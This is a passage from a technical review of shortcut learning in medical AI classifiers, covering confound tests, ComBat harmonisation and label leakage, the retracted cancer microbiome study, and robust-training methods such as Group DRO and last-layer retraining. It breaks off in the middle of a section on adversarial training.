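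*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tested whether classifiers for pleural effusion relied on the direction of the X-ray beam. The researchers trained the classifiers on datasets that varied in how strongly one beam direction correlated with the disease. They then redrew the test images as if the beam had come from the other side, and compared the outputs for the original, redrawn and control images. As the correlation in the training data grew stronger, the AUC on redrawn images fell towards chance, while the AUC on the originals fell more gradually. Performance on the original images therefore understated how much the classifiers relied on beam direction.

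The test's weak point is the generator, which might remove some of the fluid while changing the view. The AUC would then fall because there was less fluid to detect, even if the classifier didn't rely on the view, so control images are necessary. The paper also warns against using the same generator to make extra training images and to test the result, because a classifier could then look robust merely because it had adapted to that generator's edits.

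In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested a Parkinson's disease classifier by editing the network's features instead of the image. Using scans of 835 people from nine sites, they trained a causal generative model to estimate what the features would have been without the influence of the site. With these features, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing the influence of sex changed the AUC by only 0.004.

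This answers much of the question that Souza and colleagues left open. Their features also contained information about sex, but in the new test sex made almost no difference, while the site made a considerable difference. Vigneshwaran and colleagues interpret the loss of 0.09 as the benefit the classifier had gained from using the site as a shortcut. That interpretation holds only if the generative model removed only the information about the site. If patients at some sites had more advanced disease, the model may also have removed part of the intended signal.

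### Shortcut testing, step by step

A trait such as age is difficult to edit because it affects bones, heart and lungs, and it is also a real risk factor for many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore changed how much information about age the network contained. Their main example was pleural effusion in the NIH's chest X-rays.

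1. They trained a network to detect effusion, froze it, and trained a new last layer to predict age. The average error was 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a whole network trained for the purpose gave 6.4, so the features contained some information about age.
2. They gave the network two outputs from the start, one for effusion and one for age. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the layers to encode age more strongly, a negative one pushed them to lose it, and zero left an ordinary effusion classifier.
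3. They trained five networks for each of 25 factors, which made 125 networks with widely differing amounts of information about age.
4. For each network, they measured how accurately age could be read, how well the network detected effusion, and how much its true and false positive rates varied with the patient's age. They call this variation unfairness.
5. They calculated the rank correlation between the error in reading age and the unfairness, leaving out networks with an AUC below 0.8. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age treated age groups more equally, which is the sign of a shortcut.

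To check that the method worked, they repeated it on two altered versions of the data. They dropped patients from one so that the classes differed more in age, and balanced the ages across the classes in the other. They also tested a classifier of skin conditions on acne.

| Data | Age gap between the classes | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
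| Effusion, larger age gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages evened out | About none | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The correlation was strongest where the researchers had strengthened the confound and disappeared where they had removed it, as it should in a valid test. With the larger age gap, the networks with the least information about age were about half as unfair and had a slightly lower AUC.

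The experiment also provides the clearest evidence that a classifier doesn't necessarily use an attribute just because it can be read from the classifier's features. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age to the same degree, with age readable to within an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on the evened-out data, and by 47% in those trained on the data with the larger gap. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), by contrast, found age, race and sex in the features of disease classifiers for X-rays, eyes and skin, and concluded that this encoding leads to unfair results.

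The acne result is harder to interpret and is better described as undecided. The classifier was unfair, its features contained information about age, and acne was strongly associated with age. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the cause, because the correlation (−0.18) was not statistically significant. But it is close to the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. The *p*-values also treat each trained network as an observation, so they describe variation between training runs and not between patients.

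Shortcut testing is mainly useful for task-level traits that may be legitimate. Brown and colleagues count the use of a trait as a shortcut only if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance. Networks trained to detect enlarged hearts in another X-ray collection were fairer when they had less information about race, and some detected the condition as well as the original network, so using race had brought no benefit. The test would miss a cue that harmed all groups equally. It also requires retraining many networks, and it evaluates a training method more than the particular classifier a hospital has bought.

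### Heat maps

An attribution map scores each part of an image for its contribution to a classifier's output. Researchers usually display these scores as a heat map over the image. A bright spot on a metal marker is an obvious warning that the classifier may rely on the marker. But the map doesn't show which feature of a highlighted region affected the output. If a network recognises a hospital by the sharpness of its images, the map may highlight the lungs, just as it might if the network were detecting disease.

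People tend to inspect a classifier's heat maps one at a time. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues instead clustered the maps from a whole dataset, which can reveal a recurring strategy even if no one has named the cue in advance. A person still has to recognise what the maps in a cluster have in common. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps and related explanations were ineffective at revealing shortcuts that the user did not already suspect.

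*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* introduces OSCAR, a method that replaces inspection of heat maps with a calculation. It compares three networks: the one under examination, a reference network trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected trait, such as sex. For each network, OSCAR divides the heat map of every test image into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank across all the images. It then calculates the partial correlation between the examined network's ranking and the trait network's, which is the correlation that remains after subtracting what the reference network's ranking predicts. If this correlation is high, the examined network probably uses evidence similar to the trait network's.

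In the heavily skewed data, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. Only 0.5% of the training photographs and X-rays, and about 2% of the brain scans, were exceptions to the link between trait and label. As the researchers added more exceptions, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs, while worst-group accuracy rose.

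The researchers checked the locations by reducing the influence of the suspicious regions on the network's predictions. In the celebrity photographs, where gender was the cue for hair colour, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% with one type of network. Applying the same weights to other places in the image left accuracy at 21.1% on average, so the original map had found regions that mattered. For the X-rays, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% with one network and slightly lowered it with another. It may have helped less there because signs of sex are spread across a chest X-ray and fluid does not always collect in the same place.

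*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes this evidence as correlational. OSCAR needs aligned images, a record of the trait and enough data to train a balanced reference network. A developer with all three can already measure worst-group accuracy, so OSCAR mainly adds the location of a cue that people may be unable to see. The experiments used patient traits, but a scanner's signature would probably also be hard to locate, as sex was in the X-rays.

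### Statistical tests

A restricted permutation test, proposed by Neto and colleagues in 2018, estimates how much a classifier could learn from the confound alone. You shuffle the labels separately within each value of the confound, such as each hospital, and retrain the classifier on them. Each hospital keeps its own disease rate, but within a hospital, a patient's label no longer depends on their signs of disease. The amount by which the average AUC exceeds 0.5 should then measure how much the classifier can learn from the hospital alone.

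*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) identifies a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose two hospitals are equally large, with 95% of patients sick in the first and 5% in the second. After the labels are shuffled within each hospital, a patient still has a 90.5% chance (0.95² + 0.05²) of having the correct label, so the retrained classifier can still learn the signs of disease. In a simulation where the confound left no trace in the input, the AUC still rose as the link between confound and label grew stronger, so the test wrongly indicated that the classifier relied on the confound.

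Spisak's partial confounder test uses a trained classifier's predictions, so it needs no retraining. It tests whether the predictions are associated with the confound among cases with the same true label. Veitch and colleagues derived the condition that there is no such association for labels that cause the input. The test applies to both site-level and task-level confounds, but a classifier can fail it without relying on the confound. For example, the sick patients at one hospital may be sicker than those at another and so receive higher scores.

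Ferrari and colleagues proposed the Confounding Index, which combines retraining with balanced and inverted tests. The tester trains the classifier repeatedly while raising the bias *b* from 0 to 1. At *b* = 0, the confound is equally common in both classes. At *b* = 0.5, three quarters of the positive cases have one value of the confound and three quarters of the negative cases have the other, and at *b* = 1 the confound matches the label perfectly. Each classifier takes two tests, one in which the confound is fully aligned with the label in the same direction as in training and one in which it is fully reversed. The index is the area between the two results:

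Φ = ∫₀¹ [AUC_same(*b*) − AUC_reversed(*b*)] d*b*

For instance, if the gap grew steadily from 0 to 0.6, Φ would be 0.3. The tester repeats the procedure with the training bias in the opposite direction and takes the larger of the two values. The index is valid only if the first AUC rises and the second falls as the bias grows. If neither direction meets this condition, the index is undefined, probably because another confound remains unmatched.

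Ferrari and colleagues applied the index to ABIDE, a collection of brain scans of people with and without autism from 40 sites. They used logistic regression on 296 measurements of brain structure.

| Possible confound | Confounding Index |
|---|---|
| Site | 0.54 |
| Sex | 0.43 |
| Handedness | 0.01 |

An age difference of about 11 years gave an index value slightly above 0.6. The index did not come near its maximum of 1 even for differences between sites, although the same kind of classifier could tell two sites apart with an AUC of 0.99.

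The index measures how easily a given method could come to rely on a confound in a given task, regardless of the bias in the actual data, so it cannot establish whether a finished classifier does rely on it. Calculating the index also requires careful matching on every other variable, which left only about 150 people for the calculation on sex. It is useful for deciding which variables to match. The value for handedness was indistinguishable from zero, and Ferrari and colleagues suspect that many studies have excluded left-handed people for no good reason.

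## Can the confound be removed from the data?

Developers can deal with a confound before training either by collecting data in which the cue doesn't predict the label or by adjusting the measurements after collection. Good collection is more reliable, because an adjustment has to estimate the confound's effect from the same data it is meant to correct.

### Balance by design

For site-level confounds, good collection means taking sick and healthy patients from every hospital in similar proportions, which the early COVID-19 collections did not do. In a laboratory, it means processing samples in random order, although small batches may still come out uneven by chance. If a laboratory randomly divides six sick and six healthy samples into two batches of six, one batch will contain at least five sick samples about 8% of the time. Fixing the proportion of sick to healthy samples in each batch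 in advance, and randomising the rest, is safer.

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give a formula for the cost of an uneven design. Only comparisons within a batch are safe from the batch's own distortion. A batch with *n*₁ sick and *n*₂ healthy samples contributes this much information about the difference between them:

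ν = 1/(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The contributions of all batches add up. For 60 sick and 60 healthy samples in two batches, the results are:

| Batch 1 (sick, healthy) | Batch 2 (sick, healthy) | Total ν | Equivalent balanced study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 30 | 120 samples |
| 10, 50 | 50, 10 | 16.7 | 67 samples |
| 2, 58 | 58, 2 | 3.9 | 15 samples |
| 0, 60 | 60, 0 | 0 | None |

If the data are already uneven, researchers can match cases, but only by discarding some. In the second row of the table, matching would keep ten sick and ten healthy samples from each batch, or 40 of the 120. The full data hold as much information as 67 evenly balanced samples, so matching wastes information that a statistical model could use. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) point out in *Confound-leakage* that matching can also make a classifier look better than it is by removing the cases that are hardest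 to classify. Rebalancing during training avoids discarding cases but leaves the confound in the data.

### How ComBat adjusts for the site

Harmonisation statistically adjusts data to remove differences between sites or batches. The best-known method is ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced in 2007 for measurements of gene activity. Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data* explains that earlier methods often required more than 25 samples per batch, while most studies had far fewer. Fortin and colleagues later applied ComBat to brain scans, and *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) still calls it the state of the art. In brain imaging studies, ComBat usually adjusts measurements from a scan, such as the thickness of the cortex in each region.

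Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, set out the model. For each feature, a person's measurement is:

*y* = α + *x*β + γ + δε

Here α is the feature's overall mean, *x*β is the effect of covariates such as age and sex, γ is the site's shift, δ is its scale and ε is individual variation. ComBat then works in five steps:

1. It estimates α and β from everyone at all the sites.
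2. It subtracts α and *x*β from each measurement and divides the result by the feature's typical spread, σ. This gives a standardised value, *z*.
3. It averages *z* at each site to get a first estimate of the site's shift for that feature, and uses the variance of *z* to estimate the scale.
4. It pulls both estimates towards the site's typical values across all features.
5. It subtracts the shift from *z*, divides by the scale, converts back to the original units, and adds α and *x*β again.

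The fourth step helps with small sites, where the average of a single feature is unreliable. If a scanner raises most measurements, it probably raises this one too. Let *g* be the first estimate of the shift, *n* the number of people at the site, and μ and τ² the mean and variance of the site's shifts across features. The pooled estimate is:

(*n*τ²*g* + δ²μ)/(*n*τ² + δ²)

Suppose two sites have 25 people each, with the same mix of ages, sexes and diagnoses. In one brain region, the cortex averages 2.60 mm at site A and 2.40 mm at site B, and the typical spread is 0.10 mm. The first estimates of the shifts are therefore +1.0 and −1.0. Across all regions, the shifts average +0.6 at site A and −0.6 at site B, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and both scales are 1. The pooled shift for site A is:

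(25 × 0.04 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.6)/(25 × 0.04 + 1) = 0.8

A person at site A with a cortical thickness of 2.70 mm has a *z* of 2.0. Subtracting the site's shift of 0.8 leaves 1.2, so the adjusted thickness is 2.62 mm. At site B the shift is −0.8, so a thickness of 2.40 mm becomes 2.48 mm.

After this adjustment, the site averages are 2.52 and 2.48 mm, leaving a gap of 0.04 mm. The method treats this gap as chance, but if the scanner caused it, a classifier could still use it. With 400 people per site, the gap would be only about 0.005 mm. Pooling also assumes that a site's shifts in different features come from the same distribution, as *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020) notes. Pooling works less well if a scanner distorts one region much more than the others.

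Jodoin and colleagues tested ComBat on measurements from healthy adults that they had altered in known ways, so they knew what a correct adjustment should produce. ComBat corrected shifts and changes of scale well, but failed when age had a very different effect at the two sites. It needed at least 16 to 32 people from the site being adjusted, preferably with ages spanning at least 40 years. It could not properly align a site with only men to one with only women.

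### When the site and the label coincide

The example above assumed the same mix of diagnoses at both sites. Now suppose that a disease thins the cortex by 0.20 mm, that the scanner at site B reads 0.10 mm too low, and that each site has 100 people. A simple adjustment gives both sites the same average without considering the diagnosis. The average difference between healthy and sick people is then:

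| Sick at site A | Sick at site B | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 mm | 0.20 mm |
| 10% | 90% | 0.28 mm | 0.07 mm |
| 0% | 100% | 0.30 mm | 0 mm |

In the second row, the raw data exaggerate the effect of the disease and the adjusted data hide most of it. The correct figure can still be recovered, because healthy and sick people differ by 0.20 mm within each site. In the third row it can't be, because the data fit equally well whether the disease accounts for the full 0.30 mm, the scanner does, or each accounts for part of it. More patients from the same two sources would not help. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes such a design, with one treatment per batch, as extreme but not uncommon.

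Only new information can separate the two effects. Researchers can scan the same volunteers, or a standard test object, on both machines to measure the scanner's shift directly. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) mentions this option but warns that it costs money and that equipment changes over time.

Nieto and colleagues also measured how much signal ComBat removes when site and label nearly coincide. For age prediction, they took people from four collections of brain scans with age ranges that did not overlap. For dementia and milder cognitive impairment, one site had 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other had the reverse. For survival of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, nearly all the deaths came from ten hospitals and nearly all the survivors from ten others. They then compared several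 versions of the data:

| Task | Unadjusted | Adjusted, label ignored | Adjusted, label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (average error in years) | 6.20 | 15.93 | 4.28 |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Dementia or impairment (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis survival (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

When the adjustment ignored the label, the age model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Some of the losses in the other tasks may be harmless, because the unadjusted classifiers could use the site as a shortcut. When the researchers balanced the labels across sites, the unadjusted AUC for dementia was 0.71, so the fall from 0.81 to 0.64 probably overstates the loss of real signal. Adjustment therefore did damage when the confound was strong, but it hardly changed any of the results in the balanced data. Nieto and colleagues did not test confounds of intermediate strength.

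If every site has some healthy people, researchers can estimate the site's shift from them alone and then use that estimate to adjust the patients' data. Jodoin and colleagues tried this with 100 healthy people and 52 patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, all from one site. The patients remained distinct from the healthy people after the adjustment. When the researchers included the patients in the estimate, the adjustment compressed the patients' measurements into the normal range.

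### Site differences that survive

An adjustment can also remove too little. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained networks to identify which of 41 centres had produced a brain scan, using the same 1,880 scans as the later Parkinson's study. Accuracy was 85% both before and after the scans were corrected for differences in brightness. The researchers also tried maps of how far each part of a brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard brain. These maps describe shape instead of brightness, but a network still identified the centre with 54% accuracy. Differences between the centres' patients may explain some of this, since disease status was a significant confounder.

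ComBat leaves other traces of the site because it adjusts each feature separately. Suppose the thicknesses of two brain regions rise and fall together at one site but vary independently at another. ComBat can give each region the same average and spread at both sites, yet a nonlinear classifier could still identify the site from the combination of the two thicknesses. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) describes CovBat, an extension that also adjusts how features vary together.

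Measured accuracy can be wrong even when developers have removed site effects from both the training and the test data. In *Biased accuracy in multisite machine-learning studies*, Solanes, Palau and colleagues (2021) found, with simulated data and real brain scans, that accuracy was still too high, or occasionally too low, unless they also controlled for site when they calculated it. The simplest such control is to calculate accuracy within each site and average the results, as in leave-one-site-out testing.

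### When the adjustment adds the label

Many researchers include the label among ComBat's covariates so that the method preserves differences between sick and healthy people. The last column of the table above shows the results. But this version needs the label of every person whose data it adjusts, including those in the test set, and a new patient's label is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

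The ComBat formula shows how the label gets into the data. The method subtracts the covariate effect, *x*β, and divides the result by δ, but the fifth step then adds back the full *x*β. The label therefore contributes (1 − 1/δ)*x*β to the adjusted value. This is zero if the scale, δ, is exactly 1, but one sixth of the covariate effect if δ is 1.2. At that scale, with a disease effect of 0.20 mm, labeling a patient sick instead of healthy would make the adjusted thickness from the same scan 0.033 mm lower.

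Nieto and colleagues propose PrettYharmonize, a method that does not use the true test label. It adjusts each test case once for every possible label, makes a prediction from each version, and trains a second model to combine the predictions. On simulated data that contained only site effects, an ordinary classifier had a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%, while PrettYharmonize was close to chance, at 52% to 59%.

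The results on real data are less convincing. In the skewed sepsis data, PrettYharmonize had the highest AUC of any method, 0.86. But the method has to know each patient's hospital, and the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, with the same link between hospital and survival. In the balanced data, its AUC was 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 without adjustment. Some of the 0.86 may therefore reflect the link between hospital and survival.

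Preserving the label also causes problems in studies that compare groups without training a classifier. The estimate of a batch's shift always has some error, which moves every sample in the batch in the same direction. If most of the sick samples are in that batch, the error creates a false difference between sick and healthy. In the earlier design with 10 and 50 samples per batch, the 120 adjusted samples contain only as much information as 67 balanced ones. If a researcher treats them as 120 balanced samples, a test meant to give 5% false positives will give about 14%. Collecting more samples in the same proportions does not lower this rate.

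Nygaard and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing the real data in a software manual's example with random numbers. The analysis still produced too many apparently significant differences. They also reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. After ComBat adjusted the data while preserving the treatment groups, 2,011 genes appeared to differ, but only 11 did when they left the data unadjusted and included the batch in the statistical model. In a less uneven dataset from the original ComBat paper, the numbers were 1,003 and 377, and the two analyses gave broadly similar results. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls including the batch in the model "one-step" correction.

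Another common method, confound regression, can also leak information. It uses a linear model to predict each feature from the confound and keeps only the part that the model can't predict. Suppose the confound is depression, and a yes-or-no feature, coded 1 or 0, is positive for 40% of people without depression and 41% of people with it. The model predicts each group's average, and subtracting it leaves values of 0.60 and −0.40 in the first group, and 0.59 and −0.41 in the second. The feature contained almost no information about depression before, but now every value identifies the group. A linear classifier can barely use such small differences, but a decision tree, which splits cases at thresholds, can separate the groups perfectly.

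Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated this with data on bank customers, using the label itself as the confound to create the worst case. Removing the confound should have left the features useless for predicting the label, but a decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The AUC was also 0.98 when they destroyed any real signal by shuffling every feature between customers before removing the confound.

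The problem also occurs with realistic confounds. In recordings of 126 people, a classifier used speech features to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. When they removed only the depression score, the AUC was 0.91, and with shuffled features it was still 0.84. Most of the apparent improvement could come from detecting depression, which a doctor might mistake for progress in detecting ADHD.

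### The cancer microbiome

The best-known failure of this kind involved The Cancer Genome Atlas, the archive whose tissue slides Howard and colleagues studied. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020), Poore, Knight and colleagues searched the archive's genetic data for traces of bacteria and viruses. They reported distinctive microbes in most of 33 cancer types, even in patients' blood. Most of their classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate, and the study helped launch the company Micronoma.

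Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because the classifiers relied on organisms that made no sense in a human tumour, including some from extreme environments. Their paper, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), reports two separate errors.

The first error was in the counts. Sequencing machines record DNA in short fragments, called reads. Poore and colleagues set aside the reads that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbes. In the three cancer types that Gihawi and colleagues checked, they missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample. The database did not include the human genome, and many of its unfinished bacterial genomes contained human DNA by mistake, so the software counted human reads as bacteria. In bladder cancer, Poore and colleagues reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads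 per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

The second error came from normalisation, which was supposed to remove batch effects. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus, and it had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 tumours of one adrenal cancer had the same value for this virus, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A classifier could therefore use this value to recognise 90% of these tumours, although none of them contained the virus.

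To measure the effect on all the classifiers, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes for which every original count was zero. They then replaced each zero with its normalised value and ran the original study's code. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity 0.90. A classifier cannot learn anything from a table of zeros, so the normalisation must have added information about the cancer type. Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the faulty step, but they suspect that the cancer type leaked into the data during supervised normalisation, which uses known properties of the samples.

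The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* that new analyses with updated methods supported its main conclusion. *Nature* nevertheless retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), states that the evidence no longer supported the affected conclusions. By then, other papers had cited the study 610 times.

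More than a dozen later studies had used the same data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these, on cancer prognosis, after they could not reproduce its results with an updated method. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types and found that many of the earlier counts were over 1,000 times too high. Some tumours do contain bacteria that matter. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* judged many reported links between microbes and cancer unreliable, but found that the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory.

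### One age effect for every site

Adjustment can distort a comparison even without using the label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, examined what happens when researchers remove the effect of age, or another covariate, using a single estimate for all sites. They proved that at each site:

adjusted difference = true difference + (site's age effect − shared age effect) × age gap

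Adjusting for age with one estimate shared across sites can bias the comparison between patients and healthy people. Suppose the connection between two brain regions weakens by 0.010 per year of age at one site, the shared estimate is 0.006, and the patients there are ten years older on average than the healthy people. After adjustment, the patients' connection will still appear 0.04 weaker because of their age, not the disease. The bias disappears if age has the same effect at every site or if the two groups at the site have the same average age.

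Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the effect separately at each site, which requires enough people at every site. This is impossible for a new site with no labelled data, so there they use a weighted average of the earlier estimates and accept some remaining bias. The formula does not apply directly to ComBat, which adds the age effect back at the end. However, Jodoin and colleagues found that unequal age effects still distort ComBat's estimates of the site's shift and scale.

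For developers who have to combine existing data, these results suggest several rules:

1. Count the labels at each site before adjusting anything. If each label comes from its own site, collect more cases, because no adjustment will help.
2. Estimate the adjustment from the training data only. Where every site has enough healthy people, use them for the estimate and apply it unchanged to everyone else.
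3. Never use a test case's label to adjust its data. When comparing groups, include the batch in the statistical model instead of adjusting first.
4. Check whether covariates such as age have similar effects at every site. If they don't, estimate the effects separately where there are enough people.
5. Shuffle each feature between people and repeat the whole procedure. A score above chance is a sign of leakage, although Hamdan and colleagues found a case of leakage that this test missed.
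6. Report accuracy within each site, both with and without the adjustment. If accuracy rises after the adjustment, find out whether the method removed noise or added information about the label.

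## Can training make a classifier ignore the confound?

Developers can't always collect balanced data, and adjusting the measurements can do harm. They can instead leave the data unchanged and change how the classifier learns from them. Some methods give extra weight to the cases that break the link between cue and label. Others remove the cue from the classifier's features, or keep the features and correct only the final step. Almost all these methods require a record of the confound for at least some cases.

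### Giving the exceptions more weight

Suppose a shortcut fits 95% of the training cases and both labels are equally common. Two combinations of label and cue then each make up 47.5% of the data, and the other two 2.5% each. Rebalancing draws from all four groups equally often, so a case from a rare group appears ten times as often as in ordinary training. Reweighting has the same average effect, but it multiplies each case's error by a weight for its group instead. Either way, the cue no longer predicts the label. The few exceptions have to be varied enough to represent those in the data the classifier is later used on.

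A large network can undo the correction by memorising the exceptions. Developers can instead discard common cases until all groups are the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried this on Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images but only 56 in its smallest group. They kept 56 images per group, 224 in all, and discarded more than 95% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for rebalancing with all the images. The difference is within the variation between runs, so the discarded images added little. The network had already learned from everyday photographs, which probably helps explain why 224 images were enough.

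*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that equalising group sizes can lower the worst-group error when extreme values are common. The boundary of a maximum-margin classifier depends on the most extreme cases, and a larger group tends to contain more of them.

Worst-group accuracy can depend on the difficulty of the training images as well as on group sizes. *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes training on small subsets of Waterbirds. A random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, which rose to 63.7% when the subset had a better mix of groups. With that mix fixed, choosing easy images gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%.

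Some groups are also harder to learn than others, so equal weights may not give equal accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore adjust the weights during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

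min over θ of [max over *g* of (average loss on group *g*)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. At each step, the algorithm raises the influence of groups with high losses, rescales the influences to sum to one, and uses them to update the network.

This objective does little for a network that can fit every training case, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. With standard settings on CelebA, where gender is the cue for blonde hair, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger, Group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. On Waterbirds, a stronger penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%. These declines fit the theory of Bombari and Mondelli, in which such a penalty can increase reliance on a spurious feature.

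Group DRO also improved worst-group accuracy on a text task where equal sampling did not. The classifier had to decide how two sentences were related, and words such as "never" often appeared when the sentences contradicted each other. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling and 77.7% with Group DRO.

### Guessing the exceptions from early errors

Just Train Twice (JTT), a method by Liu and colleagues, does not need to know the groups during training. It works in three steps:

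1. Train an ordinary classifier for a short time.
2. Collect the training cases that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second classifier on data in which those cases appear many times.

The method assumes that the first classifier relies on the shortcut, so that its errors are mostly cases where the shortcut fails. This is plausible, because classifiers favour easily extracted features early in training. But an early classifier also gets mislabelled cases wrong, and repeating them would reinforce the wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes a reweighting method for data with both shortcuts and wrong labels.

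JTT still depends on group labels to choose its settings, such as how long to train the first classifier. Developers usually choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is a separate set of cases kept for this purpose. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with group labels in the validation set and 40.6% without them.

Other methods share this weakness. When Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on four benchmarks, choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 percentage points. With group labels in the validation set, ordinary training averaged 73.5% worst-group accuracy and JTT 74.1%, so careful tuning may account for much of JTT's apparent benefit.

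### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the intended signal even when it mostly relies on the shortcut. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

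Their method, deep feature reweighting, starts with ordinary training on all the data. The developer then replaces the last layer with a logistic regression fitted on a small set in which the groups are the same size. The results below come from their comparison.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
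| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last layer retrained | Validation, for tuning and training | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining the last layer matched Group DRO with far fewer group labels. But ordinary training can do better than the table shows. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for ordinary training, chose the best by worst-group accuracy, and reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA.

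A new last layer can't use information that the earlier layers have lost. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment with a handwritten digit above a second image. Even when the upper digit always matched the label, they could recover the lower image from the features if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but recovery was poorer if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer, so they select features from all the layers. They report better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

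Retraining only the last layer also had a limited effect on a network's preference for texture over shape. On images where the two conflicted, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Both changes lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with the new network.

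### Removing the cue from the features

Adversarial training tries to keep information about the confound out of the features altogether. The network has two outputs, one for the disease and one for the confound, both computed from the same features. The training objective for the shared layers is:

loss for the disease − λ × loss for the confound

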